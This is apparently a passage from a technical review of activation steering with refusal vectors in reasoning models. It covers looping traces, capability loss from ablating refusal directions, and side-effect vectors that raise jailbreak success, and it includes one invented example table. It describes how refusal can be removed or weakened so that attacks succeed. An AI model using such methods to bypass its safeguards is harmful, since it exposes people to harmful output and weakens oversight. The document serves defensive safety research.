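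Some evidence suggests that constant steering transfers poorly to reasoning models. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar continuously added a direction for cognitive biases, such as ignoring base rates. The direction controlled an instruction-tuned model but did not transfer cleanly to its reasoning-distilled counterpart under the same procedure. They tested biases rather than refusal, and a different strength might have worked.

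No published experiment seems to have compared steering the same reasoning model with the same refusal vector at the end of the prompt, at the first sentence, at paragraph breaks, at every thinking token and at the closing tokens, where the refusal cliff appears.

### Endless deliberation

*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares three vectors in GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model used in these refusal-steering experiments. The *harmful* vector represents how harmful the request seems before the model deliberates. The *refusal* vector is the standard one. The *mismatch* vector represents whether the prompt and the thinking trace fit together.

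Steering along the harmful vector changed behaviour smoothly, although high strengths reduced the model's general ability. The refusal vector separated the two classes of examples better than the other two vectors, but steering with it was brittle and sent the model into endless deliberation. Steering with the mismatch vector changed how much the model relied on its own reasoning. In one direction it complied abruptly, while in the opposite direction it expressed self-doubt and got stuck in recursive loops.

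For a defender, this result favours a harmfulness vector, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the harmfulness signal is the more durable one in chat models. It is also a reason not to choose a vector by how well it separates examples, since the best detector of the three was the worst at controlling the model. The result covers only one model, which was trained to reason about safety policies and may therefore respond to steering towards refusal by consulting those policies repeatedly.

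Yamaguchi and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-OSS-20B when they removed refusal directions instead of strengthening them. Removing the prompt direction raised the share of unfinished traces from 2.4% to 39.9%. Some traces got stuck in infinite loops and others turned to gibberish. In the other three models, no intervention raised the rate above 2.7%, and removing the prompt direction slightly lowered it in two of them.

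Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, offer a possible explanation for the loops. They had GPT-4o label behaviours in 500 traces from DeepSeek's distilled models, including expressing uncertainty and backtracking (abandoning the current approach and trying another). For each behaviour, they averaged the activations over the labelled tokens and the token just before them, then subtracted the average over the whole dataset to get a steering vector. They scaled every vector to the typical length of an activation and chose layers by estimating how much the vector changed the next-token probabilities. For backtracking, they chose layer 12 in the Llama 8B model, 17 in Qwen 1.5B and 29 in Qwen 14B.

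On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector made the models backtrack more and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The uncertainty vector worked the same way. Similarly, Vitenko found that adding N reduced the number of paragraphs that open with doubt and subtracting N increased it.

A safety vector computed as the difference in means between refused and answered traces may partly represent doubt, because traces that end in refusal are likely to contain sentences such as "wait, this could be dangerous". If so, adding the vector at every token would make the model more cautious about the request and also more likely to reconsider conclusions it had just reached, even in a maths problem.

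A small increase in the model's tendency to reopen the question can have a large effect. Suppose the model does this with probability p each time it could stop thinking, and each extra round takes 300 tokens. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − p).

| p | Expected rounds | Expected tokens | Chance of exceeding 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 1,500 | practically zero |
| 0.95 | 20 | 6,000 | 0.4% |
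| 0.99 | 100 | 30,000 | 33% |

Raising p from 0.80 to 0.95 makes the traces much longer, but nearly all of them still finish. At 0.99, a third of them hit the limit. Unfinished traces can therefore appear quite suddenly as α rises, and the only earlier sign may be that traces are getting longer.

Nobody seems to have confirmed that refusal vectors overlap with backtracking vectors in a reasoning model. Venhoff and colleagues found that most of the behaviours they studied had distinct directions, but they did not study refusal. An operator could check by measuring the cosine similarity between the two vectors, removing the shared component from the safety vector, and seeing whether the loops stop.

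### What the damage from removal implies

Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested how removing the thinking direction affects ordinary reasoning, running the four models on AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and BBEH Mini (especially hard reasoning tasks). Scores fell in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% in relative terms, so a score of 60% would drop to between 42% and 57%. Some of the individual differences are noisy, but ten falls out of twelve would be unlikely if ablation had no effect. They did not run these benchmarks with the prompt direction removed, the intervention that left so many traces from GPT-OSS-20B unfinished.

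They interpret the losses as a sign that the refusal direction is partly entangled with general ability. Arditi and colleagues found very little loss when they ablated refusal directions in chat models, which suggests that the entanglement is worse in reasoning models. But it may come more from the extracted vector than from refusal itself, if the thinking direction includes doubt and other habits that a model also needs for mathematics. Ablating a vector without those habits might do less damage. Ablating a random direction in the same way would show how much of the loss any ablation causes.

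These results do not carry over directly to a defender who adds a vector, because addition preserves some information that ablation destroys. Suppose two thinking tokens have components of 5 and 1 along the direction, and a later layer uses the difference between them. Ablation sets both components to 0, which erases the difference. Adding 4 to each gives 9 and 5, which leaves the difference unchanged.

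But addition can do a different kind of damage. Models like these rescale each activation to a standard length before the next attention or MLP step uses it. If the added vector is at right angles to h and a times as long, rescaling shrinks everything that was originally in h by a factor of

1 / √(1 + a²)

The original content keeps 99.5% of its size at a = 0.1, 89% at a = 0.5, 71% at a = 1 and 45% at a = 2. Ablation removes only what the activation already contains along one direction, so it may change very little on a harmless maths problem with little refusal signal. Addition still applies the full push on such a problem. The 5% to 30% loss is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the loss from adding a safety vector.

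### The search for a selective strength

Adding a refusal vector more strongly usually makes models refuse more prompts of every kind, as Joad and colleagues found in chat models. A useful strength raises refusals of harmful prompts much more than refusals of harmless ones, but two 2026 studies found that some models don't seem to have such a strength.

*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) covers models that pass each token through the same block of layers several times. With only one pass, these models largely lost the ability to refuse selectively. Adding the refusal direction back greatly improved selectivity in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, where the refusal rate rose from 32% to 91% on harmful prompts and from 49% to 69% on harmless ones, though the latter rate is still too high for practical use. In the other two models, the same edit raised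 both rates by similar amounts. The harmful-prompt refusal rate minus the harmless-prompt rate moved from −10 to −5 points in Ouro-1.4B and from 35 to 37 in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) mainly studies a fine-tuning defence but also tests whether adding a vector can reproduce the defence in an ordinary model. In Phi-4-reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-E4B, the effect was partial or worked in only one direction, and no steering strength α in the sweep switched behaviour cleanly. The researchers counted refusals by searching for standard opening phrases, a method that misses many refusals by reasoning models. They read a sample of the other responses to correct for this, but a finer sweep with a better judge might still find a usable strength.

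### Side effects of steering for other goals

An operator may also steer for reasons unrelated to safety, such as making a model more helpful or its output easier for software to read. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether vectors made only from harmless data affect refusal in the chat models Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it.

One vector made the models more compliant. The team paired 100 harmless instructions with short refusals and short agreements, and used the direction from refusal to agreement as the vector. The other vector encouraged JSON, a structured text format, and came from comparing prompts with and without a request to use it. Both vectors had the intended effect. For example, the share of Llama-2's outputs that were valid JSON rose from 61% to 74%.

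The compliance and JSON vectors also raised attack success on HarmBench's 400 direct requests in every model. The compliance vector raised the rate from 2% to 38.5% in Llama-3, and the JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama-2. The compliance result is not very surprising, because that vector is a refusal direction with its sign reversed, even though the instructions behind it were harmless. The JSON result is more worrying, because the format has nothing to do with safety.

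The effect may not have much to do with JSON, though. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) found that steering in random directions could raise harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%. The 11.5% for JSON is within that range, so a random vector of the same length might have had as large an effect.

Xiong and colleagues describe the mechanism as a loss of safety margin. Suppose a model refuses when the score w · h exceeds a threshold, where w is a direction that tracks harmfulness. Steering changes the score by

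α(w · v)

Suppose a harmful request scores 1.5 above the threshold. A jailbreak that lowers the score by 1.0 fails. If a formatting vector has w · v = −0.4 and the operator uses α = 2, steering lowers the score by another 0.8, so the score ends 0.3 below the threshold and the same jailbreak succeeds. This fits the results for CoP, an automated attack that combines several persuasive strategies. CoP succeeded against Llama-2 77% of the time without steering, 88.75% with JSON steering, and 95% with compliance steering.

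The models' token probabilities changed most in the first few tokens of the answer. In a reasoning model, those tokens would belong to the thinking trace, which might correct the error or build on it. The study did not cover reasoning models, so it is unknown which happens more often.

Vectors that shorten reasoning need especially careful safety testing. Vitenko steered models away from paragraphs that begin with words like "wait" and "but", and measured the effect on mathematics. Models may also use those paragraphs to reconsider harmful requests. An operator who uses such a vector to save money should repeat the safety tests with it on, and also test it together with any safety vector, because the two may partly cancel each other out.

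### Measuring a strength curve

A strength curve shows how a model's behaviour changes as the steering strength α rises. Attack success can fall because the model is better protected, because it refuses every request, or because its reasoning has broken down, so attack success alone can't distinguish these cases. The invented results below show what blanket refusal and broken reasoning would each look like.

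| α | Attack success | Over-refusal | Accuracy on hard problems | Median trace length | Unfinished traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 6% | 80% | 4,000 tokens | 1% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 9% | 79% | 4,300 tokens | 1% |
| 0.5, vector A | 6% | 48% | 76% | 900 tokens | 1% |
| 0.5, vector B | 5% | 7% | 41% | 15,000 tokens | 45% |

At α = 0.5, vector A mostly makes the model refuse early, and the short traces suggest that the model skips much of its thinking. Vector B stops the model from answering, so it produces few harmful answers and few refusals of harmless prompts. Someone who measured only attack success and over-refusal would choose this setting over α = 0.2, the only reasonable one in the table.

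The results table should therefore list unfinished traces in their own column and also give the attack success rate for finished responses alone. Trace length can show that a vector suppresses thinking, and it can show, before many traces hit the limit, that a vector is pushing the model towards loops. The accuracy test should include problems that need long reasoning, since AlphaSteer's loss of 16 to 26 points on MATH-500 would have been much less obvious on short questions. The over-refusal test should use harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

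The number of prompts matters as much as the choice of measures. If one strength gives an attack success rate of 40% and another gives 30%, the standard error of the difference is about 15 points with 20 prompts per strength and about 3 points with 400. Running every strength on the same prompts reduces this error somewhat. The operator should then confirm the chosen strength on new prompts.

The curve also applies to only one position and one layer, so an operator who switches from steering once to steering every token has to measure it again. Stating α relative to the length of the activation vector, as Li and colleagues and Vitenko both do, makes curves from different models easier to compare. A random vector of the same length should go through the same tests to show how much of the apparent protection comes from simply disturbing the model.
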